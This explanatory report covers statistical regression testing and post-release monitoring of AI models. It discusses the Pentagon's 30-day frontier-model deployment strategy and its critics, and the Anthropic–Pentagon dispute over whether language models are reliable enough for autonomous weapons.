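A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. Testers need to compare the versions case by case, because new errors may not show up in an average. Suppose the old model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and the new one corrects 30 of its mistakes but makes 20 new ones. Accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent, but a commander should still reject the update if the 20 new errors are all missed missile launchers.

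If an updated model makes no new errors on the usual 299 independent cases, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the update breaks fewer than 1 per cent of the cases that used to work. With a language model, they also have to repeat each case, because a single success may be luck. To claim with the same confidence that the model succeeds more than 95 per cent of the time on one task, they need 59 successes in a row, so 100 critical tasks need 5,900 runs. A model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time on each task would still fail this test on nearly half of them. A realistic plan would therefore allow some failures and use more runs.

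Computing time is a small obstacle to testing a new model. Gemini 4 Neon took about 21 minutes and cost $6.44 per task in Artificial Analysis' tests. At that rate, 5,900 runs would cost about $38,000 and take less than a day with 100 running at once. Writing good tasks and checking the answers takes much longer, but testers can do most of this before the new model arrives.

Monitoring after release catches problems that the tests missed if reviewers check enough outputs. If they check 100 random outputs a week and the error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, they can expect four errors instead of two. But they would see four or more in about one week in seven even if the rate had stayed at 2 per cent. With 1,000 outputs a week, they could expect 40 errors instead of 20, a rise that is very unlikely to be due to chance. A supplier that replaces its model every few weeks may leave reviewers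 too little time to collect this evidence for any one version.

Users also need to know about some updates that the law permits without a new assessment. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling them about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. If accuracy for older patients falls from 94 to 90 per cent, the system may still comply, but doctors should check those patients more carefully. Announcing every change would lead busy doctors to stop reading the notices.

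### Thirty days from release to deployment

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 calls for deploying new frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of their public release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. The department's 2024 manual on testing AI is policy, not statute, so the board could in principle waive the manual's rule about keeping an independent test set from developers.

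The strategy's argument for speed is that military AI is a race, and that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned models. Speed may also improve safety, because Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke fewer rules. A unit that waits a year for approval may spend that year with a worse model. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the 30-day rule but agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago.

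Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon has sped up adoption without building the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May, it increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. They say the presidential memorandum of June 2026 named no office to carry out its assurance pillar and directed no money to it. The memorandum's deadline for standard testing methods is 120 days, while the strategy allows 30 days for deploying a model.

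They add that haste can be self-defeating, because operators stop using a system when nobody has worked out how it fails. Operators may also trust a system too much when it gives fluent answers with precise coordinates. Despite the rush, the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

Whether 30 days is enough depends on what the new model will do. A month is reasonable if the model replaces an older one that drafts summaries, and testers already have the tasks, pass marks and a way to restore the old version. It is too short for a new use that could lead to an attack, such as ranking targets, as Claude reportedly did in the Iran campaign. Testers would first have to define failure, collect realistic cases and measure how many errors the operators catch. Setting the deadline by the model's use instead of its release date would keep most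 of the benefit of speed.

### Are language models reliable enough for autonomous weapons?

This question was part of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement in February that frontier models were not reliable enough for this, but accepted that such weapons might prove necessary for national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement.

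Amodei's statement gave no failure rate, and no test of Claude in such a weapon appears to be public. Evidence from other tasks supports caution. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when nobody reviews its actions. The most accurate agent in their study completed 80 per cent of its tasks, which involved web searches and airline bookings. That result can't provide an error rate for choosing targets, and newer models may do better.

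The Pentagon reasonably argues that a supplier shouldn't decide alone what is reliable enough, since the armed forces answer for how they use a weapon, but the Pentagon then has to provide the evidence. Showing that a model wrongly selects a target in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters would again take 2,995 independent, realistic trials without such an error. If each new model had to be in service within 30 days, testers would have to run about 100 trials a day and start again with every release.
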